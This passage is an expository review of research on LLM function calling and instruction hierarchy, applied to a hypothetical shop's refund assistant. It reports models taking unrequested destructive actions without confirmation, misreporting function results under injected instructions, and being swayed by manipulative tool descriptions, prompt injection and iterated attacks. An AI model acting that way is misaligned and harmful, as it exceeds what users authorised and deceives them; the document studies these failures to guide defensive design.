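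Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, ran 14 models on 309 single-request tasks from the current version, BFCL v4. A task counted as solved only if the model made every required call with the right arguments. The models answered once with the usual JSON calls and once with a short Python program that called the same functions. Five of the results, in per cent:

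| Model | JSON calls | Python program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.9 | 55.0 |

The margin of error is 4 to 5 points, so the small differences mean little. But GPT-5.6-Terra gained more than 10 points by writing its calls as a program. The functions were the same both times, so some of its errors with JSON must have come from the form of the call rather than from misunderstanding the descriptions. GPT-4o and two other older models also lost points over form when they used Python, because they wrote line breaks in a way that crashed the programs.

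All 309 tasks require a call, so they don't penalize a model that always calls a function. The full leaderboard scores abstention separately, and the results can be quite different. According to *TOUMAII* (2026), which presents training data for function calling, a Granite model with 3 billion parameters made 87% of BFCL's simpler single-request calls correctly. It made no call in 76% of the cases where no function was suitable, and completed only 20% of the long conversations in which a needed function was temporarily missing.

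Further training on the new data raised the share of cases in which the model rightly made a call from 81.25% to 87.5%, but lowered the share in which it rightly held back to between 66% and 69%. (The first two percentages equal 13 and 14 out of 16, so the gain may be a single case.)

### Whether to call

The most detailed work on this decision, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, October 2026), examines the internals of seven open models with 4 to 24 billion weights, mainly Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B calls a tool, its first token is a special marker, so the decision is visible at the start of the answer.

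The team wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in only one verb. For example, one request might ask the model to "write" a function and the other to "discuss" it. "Write" led to a function call and "discuss" to an ordinary answer. They collected 500 such pairs for each model, keeping only those in which the verb changed the model's decision. The pairs show that one word can determine whether a model calls a function, but they can't show how often this happens.

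Around each request stood three other pieces of text: instructions about the model's role, the function description (or schema) and a format template that showed how to write a call. Gong and colleagues removed these pieces in turn and measured the average probability that Qwen3-8B would start with a call:

| Text around the request | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All three pieces | 0.85 | 0.004 |
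| No format template | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| No function schema | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template makes the model tend to call functions. When the template was the only text added to the request, the model called a function almost every time, even when the user only wanted a discussion. Adding the schema made the calls depend on the request. Length alone explains part of this effect, because unrelated text as long as the schema also helped the model distinguish requests that needed a function call from requests for discussion, though less well. The tendency also depends on the message containing a relevant task, since the model never called a function in response to an empty message or an unrelated question.

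Gong and colleagues then looked for the decision in the model's internal values. They took these values at layer 24, at the last position of the prompt, and averaged the difference between the two versions of 300 pairs:

μ = average of ( values after "write" − values after "discuss" )

Adding the vector μ to the model's internal values made it call a function on every held-out request for analysis, and subtracting μ stopped every call on the requests for action. After rescaling, μ also worked every time with functions for searching the web, querying a database and sending email, although the team had derived it only from programming tasks.

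The vector had a weaker effect in long conversations. The team tested this on the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, a test for customer-service agents, with prompts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and 16 to 43 functions. Adding the vector turned 70.0% of text answers into calls, and subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect is real, but other things clearly also influence the decision in conversations this long. In the other six models, 48% to 85% of decisions switched, averaged over adding and subtracting the vector.

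The word "discuss" suppresses Qwen3-8B's existing tendency to make the call, while "write" mostly leaves that tendency unchanged rather than triggering the call itself. When the researchers switched off the five internal features, out of about 655,000, that contributed most to the suppression, the model made calls on a quarter of the requests for analysis.

Customers of a commercial supplier can't add vectors to the model. The supplier's interface usually inserts the format template too, so customers get a model already inclined to call functions and have to restrain it through the text they write. The results suggest that a function description can help them do this. But Gong and colleagues removed or replaced whole schemas and didn't compare good wordings with bad ones. They also didn't check whether the calls were correct.

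### Calling or asking

In a shop, the model can often ask for missing information instead of calling a function or answering. BFCL has conversations designed to test this, including one in which the user wants to buy shares but doesn't say which. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program skips the turn on which the model should ask, because it checks only turns with a reference call. The scripted user also never answers a question. A model that guesses a company is therefore not penalized on that turn, while one that asks again later fails the whole conversation.

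Each of these conversations has a twin in which the information is present. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to score the decision itself:

decision accuracy = ½ · ( share of complete requests on which the model acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back )

"Acts" here means that the model attempts a call that changes something, such as placing an order. A model that always acts and one that always asks both score 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the best of seven models, but it ranked sixth under BFCL's own scoring of the same conversations. Qwen3.6-27B, which ranked first under BFCL's scoring, acted on 97.8% of the complete requests but held back on only 56.5% of the incomplete ones.

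One added line that told GPT-5.4 not to ask and to act directly raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. Its decision accuracy hardly changed. In the conversations with a missing value, the share of incomplete requests on which it attempted an action doubled, from 11.4% to 22.8%. The opposite line improved the decision accuracy of another model, Gemma 4 31B, by 4.5 points, and its official score fell in three of four categories. A shop that chooses its model or its wording by the official score could easily end up with an assistant that guesses order numbers. (A flat ban on calling a function is a different matter, because a customer may then ask for the forbidden call.)

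Models can also call functions too rarely. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave models that operate a computer a choice between clicking through menus and calling one of 158 functions. They counted the tasks that a model completed while using a function if one helped, or using none if none helped. The highest rate was 36.3%. This understates how often models chose correctly, since failed tasks never count towards it, and even Claude 4 Sonnet completed only 43.3% of the tasks with 50 steps and functions available.

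### Which function

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much the wording of a description affects the choice between functions. They took BFCL requests that a single function could handle and gave the model two copies of that function, one with an edited description. They then counted how often the model used each copy correctly.

The first result has nothing to do with wording. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second copy correctly. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. The numbers below show how many times as often the models used the edited copy as the original:

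| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, to be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Statement that the function is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models. Across ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, the combination worked less well, with correct use in 56.3% of cases against 18.3% for the original. The boastful claim alone did better, with 81.8% against 7.3%. The team had selected the edits for their effect on the first two models, which may be why the combination worked less well across the ten.

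This did no harm in the experiment because the two copies were identical, and GPT-4.1 still handled around 80% of requests correctly. With real functions, though, a model could choose the worse one just because its author praised it more.

This hardly matters as long as the shop writes all its own descriptions. But it may also want to connect outside functions, such as parcel tracking from two delivery companies. A common way to do this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers functions, and any assistant that supports the protocol can read their descriptions and call them. The descriptions go into the model's prompt as the supplier wrote them. A supplier that earns money from each call has a reason to write "should be called whenever possible", and the shop may never read the sentence.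 The shop can protect itself fairly easily by offering the model only one function for each purpose and replacing the supplier's descriptions with its own.

### The quality of published descriptions

Far more descriptions are careless than manipulative, to judge by an audit from February 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 public MCP servers in March 2025 and compared the descriptions of their functions with the code. They counted:

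- 7,894 cases of names that other functions also used, or about 73% of the collection
- 3,572 confusing explanations of what a function does
- 3,449 explanations that gave a parameter the wrong meaning
- 3,093 descriptions that did not mention what the function returns
- 2,972 descriptions that did not mention when to use it

GPT-4o mini, a small language model, produced most of the list by comparing each description with its code and sorting the problems it found, so the counts are estimates. The problems also differ in seriousness. A wrong description of a parameter can cause errors in every call, while a name like "read_file" causes trouble only if an assistant is connected to two servers that both use it.

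Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of repairing descriptions. They formed ten groups of five real servers and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. The servers in each group did the same job, such as managing files or calendars. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. They replaced all names with random codes to rule out names as an explanation, and kept the new descriptions about as long as the old ones.

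In a separate test, the researchers varied one quality of the function descriptions at a time. A clear statement of what the function does and when to use it made the most difference, with a selection rate of 17.8% compared with 6.2% for an unclear one. Accuracy came next (15.9% and 7.1%), then completeness (14.3% and 8.4%), while conciseness made very little difference. Clarity of purpose mattered most when users wrote only a few words, such as "Read file", and completeness mattered more for detailed requests.

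These experiments measured only which server the model chose, not whether it then completed the task. Faghih and colleagues had shown that models also prefer descriptions with empty praise, so a preference for the repaired text doesn't prove that it is more useful. Some of the 72% may come from the same effect, because the repairs included explicit statements of when to call the function.

### With what arguments

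Hallinan and colleagues measured completed tasks instead. They took 150 BFCL tasks with two to four functions each and removed parts of the documentation. In every version, they made the function names meaningless. With the full documentation, GPT-5 completed 95% of the tasks. When they kept the explanations but removed all information about parameters, it completed none, because it kept calling functions without arguments.

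They then had a second model repair the documentation. Their procedure, ToolObserver, runs in a loop:

1. The assistant attempts the task with the documentation it has.
2. The second model reads the record of calls, results and error messages, and rewrites the descriptions.
3. The assistant tries again, until the descriptions no longer change.

Two or three rounds were usually enough, and success rose from zero to 86%. GPT-5 reached 80% even when it started with neither explanations nor parameters. An older method that tests each function separately on invented requests reached 44% and used 7.5 times as many tokens for its trials. EasyTool, which only condenses existing documentation, couldn't help in these two cases because there was little or nothing about parameters to condense.

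The method works because a call with missing arguments produces an error message that the second model can learn from. Mistakes that produce no error are much harder to find. In another test, the assistant played chess by choosing at each move among three chess programs of different strength. GPT-5 chose the strongest program every time with documentation and in 24.9% of cases without it. ToolObserver raised the latter figure only to 29.1%. A wrongly described refund limit is more like the chess case, because if the function pays out without an error, nothing in the record shows that the order was too old.

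Developers often add examples to function descriptions to prevent wrong arguments. The MCP guidelines recommend this, and Hallinan and colleagues cite earlier work in which shorter descriptions with added examples improved results. Direct evidence is limited, however. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, the tool with an example in its description received more calls than its copy without one, but GPT-4.1 handled 80.4% of requests correctly, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical. Those requests were simple, and an example probably helps more when a parameter has an unusual format that constrained decoding doesn't already enforce, such as a date with the year first or a number with a prefix.

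### How many functions to offer

A long list of functions mostly doesn't confuse the model if the additional functions are unrelated to the request. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with 300 BFCL requests in which the number of available functions rose from 2 to 64. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and none of the 29 wrong choices in the test was one of the added functions. The same system was much worse at deciding whether any function applied, with 52% accuracy on a separate set of 100 cases, compared with 98.4% for choosing the function.

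Patel, Sen and colleagues got a similar result with 128 functions, most of them from unrelated fields. Accuracy with JSON calls fell by 2.3% on average, or less than one task out of 31 per model.

Similar functions are a bigger problem. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, built a set of 100 artificial functions for calendars, email and files that deliberately included near-duplicates and functions that would be right only at a later step. Four models worked on 102 tasks of several steps each, with different selections of functions on offer:

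| Functions on offer at each step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| The five that best matched the request by keyword | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| One, chosen by what it requires and produces | 98.0% | 2,528 |

Offering five functions worked worse than offering 100, presumably because the keyword search often left out the one needed for the next step. This suggests that the number of functions was not the main difficulty. The best method used a short record for each function, which listed what must be known before the call and what will be known after it. A calendar update, for example, requires the identifier of an event. The filter then offered only the function whose requirements were met and whose result advanced the task.

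The model doesn't have to choose when it is offered only one function, so the 98% is mostly due to the filter. The functions were also simulated, and their requirements were unusually tidy. But the records show what ordinary descriptions omit. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the records from the documentation alone, the filter offered the right next function in only 84.1% of steps. Models had read that a calendar search "returns a list of events" and missed that the list contained the identifiers the next function needed. When the model could also see logs of actual calls, the filter offered the right function at every step.

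Small models seem to gain the most from a good selection of functions. In *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling*, Patel, Belli and colleagues (2025) chose which functions to offer the model at each step, based on the request and the calls so far. Most of their models were small enough to run on a phone or a laptop. Success rates were between 23% and 104% higher than with methods that used only the request or only the previous calls.

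The kitchenware shop has perhaps half a dozen functions, so length isn't an issue. Pairs like issue_refund and cancel_order are a bigger concern, because a customer's "I don't want it any more" could fit either. Each description can mention the other function and explain how the two differ.

### When to stop

BFCL measures the last of the four decisions poorly, because in long conversations it compares only the final state of the simulated services. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out that extra calls don't lower a model's score as long as the final state is right. BFCL's 128 functions for these conversations include some that delete files, send messages or spend money, but no description mentions such an effect.

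To find out what each function actually does, Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 in BFCL's own simulators and compared the state before and after. Two people and two language models then judged which changes were destructive, meaning that a call deletes data, reaches other people, moves money or acts in the physical world. Kovalenko and Redchych used these labels to recheck each call in the logged conversations of 11 open models. The model with the best official score lost 14.5 points when unrequested destructive calls counted as failures. Unnecessary steps accounted for 2% to 28% of the text the models processed.

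The researchers added the missing information to the descriptions, using MCP's labels for functions that are read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. This made no measurable difference for any of eight models.

They also replaced the silent scripted user with one who answers when a model proposes a destructive call. The models that asked questions gained up to four points, but mostly because they asked for missing details. Of the 712 conversations that required at least one destructive call, no model completed more than six with a confirmation before every such call. Evidently these models don't ask for permission by default, even when a user is there to give it. The shop's description will probably work better than a label such as "destructive", because it explicitly requires confirmation. Still, the finding is a strong reason to keep the confirmation button in the code.

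### A better refund description

Suppose that a hurried programmer at the shop had written this:

```
{
  "name": "process",
  "description": "The best function for refunds. Use whenever possible.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

A version that takes the experiments into account is longer:

```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
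  "description": "Pays back the full price of one order. The payment
     cannot be undone. Use it when the order is at most 30 days old
     and the customer has confirmed the item and the amount. If the
     confirmation is missing, ask for it and wait. Do not use it for
     questions about refunds. To stop an order that has not been sent,
     use cancel_order. Returns 'Refunded' with the amount, or 'Refused'
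     with the reason. Call it once per order, then tell the customer
     the result.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Number of the order on file, e.g. 4417.
           Not the customer number."
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The explanation of the parameter has the firmest support. GPT-5 could do nothing without information about parameters, and "id" might mean the order, the customer or the complaint. The shop's software can also fill in the number itself, as OpenAI advises. The audit by Wang and colleagues supports the plain statement of what the function does and when to use it, since this quality had the largest effect on selection. The distinctive name avoids the most common fault in their collection, but it will matter only if the shop connects functions from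 elsewhere.

"Use whenever possible" was removed because of the results of Faghih and colleagues. The sentence is useful only for getting the model to choose one function over a competing one, and the shop has no competing function. It may well also encourage refunds that nobody has requested, although their experiment didn't test that. The sentence about questions is an inference from the work of Gong and colleagues, in which the schema helped the model distinguish a request for action from a request for discussion. The instruction to ask for a missing confirmation has somewhat better support, since a single such line improved Gemma's decisions in the test by Liu and Han. The description of the result follows from the calendar example of Babu and Iyer. It also gives the model a reason to report a refusal instead of trying again.

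The evidence is weakest for the warning that the payment cannot be undone, because labels about effects made no difference in eight models. The warning adds only a few tokens, so the shop may as well keep it. The same goes for "once per order", but the function itself should reject a second refund.

Nobody has tested this exact text, but the shop can do so in a small test with a few hundred old messages. The set needs some messages that clearly call for a refund, some that only ask about refunds, some that lack the confirmation, and some that are really cancellations. The shop can then run the assistant on every message with each description, using a copy of issue_refund that pays out no money, and count the four kinds of error separately.

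## Tests in which instructions conflict

A customer with a 45-day-old blender asks the kitchenware shop's assistant for a refund and insists that the 30-day limit doesn't apply to regular customers. The system prompt contains no such exception. The model has to go against either the shop or the customer, whereas in the tests with long lists of rules it could in principle follow every rule at once.

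Suppliers settle such cases with a ranking, the order of authority, also called the instruction hierarchy. System instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text returned by functions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists four levels (system, developer, user and tool), and the shop's prompt would count as the developer's. A lower-ranking instruction still applies if it is compatible with those above it, so the customer can ask for an answer in Spanish. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, express this as a subtraction:

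instructions in force = all instructions − those that conflict with a higher-ranking one

### Training the order of authority

A language model does not inherently rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of that time to a computer on which every program runs with full access rights, because text from a stranger could carry as much weight as text from the developer. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conversations with either compatible or conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction,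 or to refuse if no useful answer was possible.

The trained model was better at resisting attempts to override its instructions in all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack left out of its training. Wallace and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, a system message that explained the ranking in plain words, but it worked much less well than training. Adding that message to the trained model sometimes gave the best results of all. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

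These results are for an old model, but suppliers still train models for the same purpose. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it had further trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts simple enough for a short program to grade the responses. The model's score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95. OpenAI found no loss of capability, although the model's win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

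Training has not covered every kind of conflict equally well. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes pairs of complete tasks in which the system message tells the model to process the user's text, and the user's message tells it to process the system's. Recent small models still struggled with these before fine-tuning. The number of ranks is also small. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a text's authority depends on a few role labels fixed during training. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels. If the shop connects its assistant to its own warehouse and an outside delivery company, the results from both have the same rank because both arrive as function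 output.

### Role markers are tokens too

The markers that separate the shop's text from the customer's are themselves only tokens, with whatever influence training has given them.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured this influence in eight openly available models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as an answer in JSON and an answer in plain prose. When a model received only one of the two, it complied more than 94% of the time. When one stood in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the system prompt won between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. They then put both requirements into the user's message and calculated

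authority effect = share won by the system prompt − share won by the same instruction when it comes first in the user's message

For Gemma-4-31B the effect was +0.45, so the system role helped a great deal. For Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.29, so the shop's instruction would have worked better in the customer's own message. For Gemma-3-27B the system role had almost no effect (+0.02), probably because the model's chat template has no separate system role and adds the system text to the user's message.

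### IH-Benchmark

A broader test, from July 2026, includes commercial models. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, work at the security company HiddenLayer. They generated 2,688 scenarios from templates:

- 499 in which a user contradicts the system prompt
- 1,824 in which text returned by a function contradicts the user
- 365 controls without any conflict

The conflicts involve matters such as answer format, permitted topics, accuracy, confidential data and function use. Some scenarios have a one-line system prompt, while others simulate an assistant for coding, retail or health support that chooses its own function calls. McCauley and colleagues ran each of 32 model configurations five times on every scenario. A program marked each run as a pass or a fail, with a language model as judge where meaning mattered. The judge's decisions matched those of human markers on all 300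 answers checked. The averages weight each type of requirement equally, however many scenarios it has.

Mean compliance was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when function output contradicted the user. On the controls it was 96.6% and 98.3%, so the conflicts caused most of the failures. Overall scores ran from 32.9% to 97.8%. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | User against system prompt | Function output against user | Overall |
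|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 32.9 |

The means are a poor guide to any particular assistant because they depend on which models the team included. Some are old, such as GPT-4o, and several appear more than once with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and the whole Gemini family are missing, and GPT-5.6 Terra served only as the judge. Newer models may well do better. The lower half of the table is more relevant to a company that uses a cheap open model.

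Models handled conflicts involving function output much better when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 complied in 81.2% of these conflicts without reasoning, 94.2% with a little reasoning and 97.2% with a medium amount. Reasoning raised Grok 4.20's compliance by only 8 points in these conflicts, but by 21 points when the user contradicted the system prompt.

The results for rules about functions are the most useful ones for the refund assistant. In these scenarios the system prompt restricts the use of functions and the user's request would break the restriction:

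| Rule in the system prompt | Mean compliance |
|---|---|
| Call no functions at all | 53.2% |
| Call only one named function | 70.4% |
| Do not call one named function | 89.5% |
| Use a function only with permitted arguments | 91.5% |

McCauley and colleagues don't explain why the broadest ban was the weakest. The result fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the standard text about how to write a call already inclines a model to make one. A total ban also contradicts the function descriptions in the same prompt, which encourage the model to use the functions. If the shop wants no calls in a conversation, its software can leave the descriptions out. The limit on arguments is closer to the shop's 30-day rule, but 91.5% compliance would still let through about one forbidden refund in 12.

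When the conflicting text came from a function, models resisted unwanted actions better than unwanted changes to their answers. They refrained from closing other customers' support tickets in 94.0% of cases, but kept to the right language in only 45.9%. When the text included an instruction to misreport what the function had returned, they reported it correctly in 45.4%. Safety training may partly explain the difference, and McCauley and colleagues could not rule this out. A model may also treat a change of language as harmless. The weaker resistance to changed answers is still a problem for the shop, because no check in the refund function will detect that a supplier's product text has made the assistant describe a kettle falsely.

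### What stronger wording adds

McCauley and colleagues wrote each system rule in several versions of different strength. On the 99 scenarios that existed in every version, mean compliance was 78.3% when the prompt only stated the rule and 93.2% when it also closed some loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Compliance rose from 33.1% to 70.6% for Qwen 3 235B and from 98.4% to 100% for GPT-5.4.

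A third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the mean fell to 85.0%. A model that kept the original rule but declined in its own words now failed, so the lower score doesn't show that models broke that rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, presumably mostly because it didn't use the prescribed wording. A fixed refusal text is therefore a second rule with its own failure rate, and the shop should ask for one only if it needs the exact words.

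Warnings about function output raised compliance more gradually, from a mean of 63.4% without a warning to 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. The effect again varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Nova 2 Lite, a small Amazon model, both started at about 31%, but the detailed warning raised Grok's compliance to 88.9% and Nova's to only 35.2%.

These gains are larger than any in the earlier experiments on tone. Dong and colleagues found no benefit from a general encouragement to follow instructions well. The strengthened rules probably worked because they told the model what to do in the exact situation it then faced. The refund prompt could include a sentence such as "Customers cannot change the 30-day limit, whatever reason they give." But most of these scenarios test a single rule. A shop that adds three protective sentences to each of 20 rules will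 have a much longer prompt, with the problems that long lists bring.

Models complied with the system prompt slightly more often when the user openly asked them to break a rule (85.8%) than when the user made an ordinary-looking request that would have meant breaking the same rule (83.1%). Tests that use only open requests to break rules would therefore make the assistant look a little safer than it is.

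### Position, role and label

Unlike a customer's message, a system prompt comes first, carries the system role, and is usually worded in a way that identifies it as the company's policy. When a model ignores a system prompt, any of these differences could be the reason. In October 2026, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava separated these differences in *Position, Role or Label?* by sending the same sentences in different places, under different roles and with different labels.

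The study used 1,080 scenarios, each with two to five instructions that no answer could satisfy together. In one scenario, five sources each give a different instruction for how to write the names in a data file. A program checked which instruction the model had followed. The team collected almost 1.9 million answers from 14 open models of the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with reasoning on and off where possible, for a total of 26 configurations. The percentages below leave out answers that followed none of the instructions.

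Position had a strong effect, but its direction depended on whether the conflicting lines were in the same message. The first line took precedence 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The shop's rules always come first but in their own message, so they don't get the advantage of being the first line within a shared message.

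Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy in the system message over a conflicting later instruction 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models did so 12% to 42% of the time. The rates for OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models were 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the order of authority, which is a plausible reason for the difference, though the families also differ in other ways. Counting answers that followed neither instruction lowers the rate to 51% for the larger gpt-oss model and 35% for the smaller one.

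To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues placed the policy first, either as a real system message or as a user message labelled "Operator policy". In tasks that involved calling a function or writing a file, compliance was lower with the real system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The policy's position relative to the function descriptions may have caused this difference. Those descriptions are part of the system message, so the real policy stood beside them, while the labelled copy came after them. In formatting tasks, where the model had no functions to use, the system role never lowered compliance in this way. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time as a real system message, compared with 54% to 63% as labelled user text.

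Balp-Straffon and colleagues moved an instruction out of a shared message as well as into the system role, so the loss of the first line's advantage may partly explain the negative values they found.

Sending the policy after the competing line raised the policy's success rate by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. This supports the practice of repeating important rules after the customer's latest message. It's only a partial remedy, since Qwen 3 followed the later policy more than half the time in only three of its ten configurations. The preference for later text also favors a function's output, which arrives even later than the repeated policy.

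At most 2.9% of the answers to two-way conflicts flagged the contradiction or hedged, as far as a search for typical phrases could detect, so a shop can't count on its assistant to say when it has ignored a rule. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority, no configuration followed even a two-level ranking in as many as 95% of usable answers. Most of the instructions were single artificial sentences, and the team tested no commercial models, so the percentages may not apply to the model a shop gets from its supplier.

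### Where reasoning models fail

Kariyappa and Suh studied where models go wrong in following the order of authority among instructions. A model has to identify the relevant instructions, work out which one prevails, and write an answer that respects the result. They used models whose written reasoning they could read, and had a language model find the earliest of these steps that failed in each wrong answer.

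They tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system rule and the conflicting request. Violations generally increased with the number of exchanges. On format rules, Qwen mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two were close together, but increasingly overlooked the system rule altogether as the text between them grew. On safety rules, Claude mainly reasoned correctly about what to do but then broke the rule in its answer. In one example, the user asked for a description of the instructions in the form of program code. The model's reasoning correctly stated that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the program it wrote included the secret code.

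A smaller experiment shows how far following a rule and recognising a conflict can come apart. The system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and at the end the user asked for a version in French. With one exchange in between, Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time. With eight, it never did. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked it only whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it gave the right answer almost every time. The information was still available to the model, and it used the information when the question was about nothing else. (They built a check on this finding, which belongs with the defences outside the prompt.)

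Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached an answer. Their three categories are most useful as a guide to what to try first. A reminder near the end of the prompt may help a model that has lost track of the rule, but it will help less if the model has stated the rule correctly and then broken it.

### A signal inside Llama

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a model's internal values at the last token before the answer to train simple classifiers that predicted which instruction it would follow. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. On data split evenly between the two outcomes, where guessing would be right half the time, the best classifier reached 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the messages reached 80%, so the internal values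 contained a good deal of information beyond those two features.

The team then tried to change the outcome. For each of four conflicts, they found a direction in the model's internal values that separated the two outcomes. They averaged the four directions and added the average to those values at layer 12 while the model wrote. Among coherent answers, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 0.156, so a direction that predicts the outcome well doesn't necessarily control it.

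The classifier predicts which side the model will follow, which doesn't show that the model has recognised which side it should follow. As the team points out, any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases. The steering result covers one small model and four conflicts about format and style, and steering had practically no effect in two of the eight arrangements. It does establish that steering can shift Llama's preference for the user without retraining. No wording in the experiment shifted it nearly as much, and a system prompt written in a more authoritative style made almost no difference to this model.

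### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone with no authority places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a product review. The conflicts between function output and user in IH-Benchmark are a mostly mild form of it, since most of the injected instructions asked for something harmless. McCauley and colleagues presented these instructions in four ways, and mean compliance ranged from 64.0% to 75.4%. A detailed warning in the system prompt roughly halved the gap between the easiest and the hardest presentation, from 14.8 to 7.9 points. The presentation that was hardest on average was the easiest for Grok 4.20, so a list of dangerous cases doesn't carry over from one model to another.

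Claude Opus 4.6 passed all of these scenarios in all five runs. That is strong evidence about the 1,824 scenarios, but an attacker isn't limited to them and can keep changing the text until something works. Kariyappa and Suh tested this difference. Letting GPT-5.3 check itself cut its violations by up to 86% when the attacks were fixed. When a second model revised each attack in the light of the replies, the best reduction was 45%. (The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.)

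A warning in the system prompt can make injected instructions succeed less often, but it can't stop them entirely, because the model receives the warning and the injected text as parts of one sequence and has to weigh them against each other every time. A shop that lets its assistant read customer reviews should assume that some review will eventually influence an answer, and decide what the assistant may do with that in mind.

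### When the user should win

All these tests mark answers right or wrong according to which instruction the model followed, so they treat every breach alike. In the IH-Benchmark averages, rules about the format of answers count as much as rules about confidential data. A model can also pass by refusing to answer if the rule is a prohibition. But when McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 passes from the conflicts with function output, the model had fully completed the user's task in 79% of them and largely completed it in another 17%. Their scenarios also contain only one message from the user, whereas a real customer may argue for several rounds.

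A harder problem is that the higher-ranking instruction shouldn't always win. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which users can. For example, the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, despite a default rule against abuse. The shop's prompt contains both kinds. "Be brief" is a default, so a customer who asks for a full explanation of the refund policy ought to get one, while the 30-day limit is meant to hold whatever the customer wants. The wording of the two instructions doesn't show this difference. The shop can make it clear by writing "Be brief unless the customer asks for more detail", and should then count a long answer to such a request as correct in its tests.

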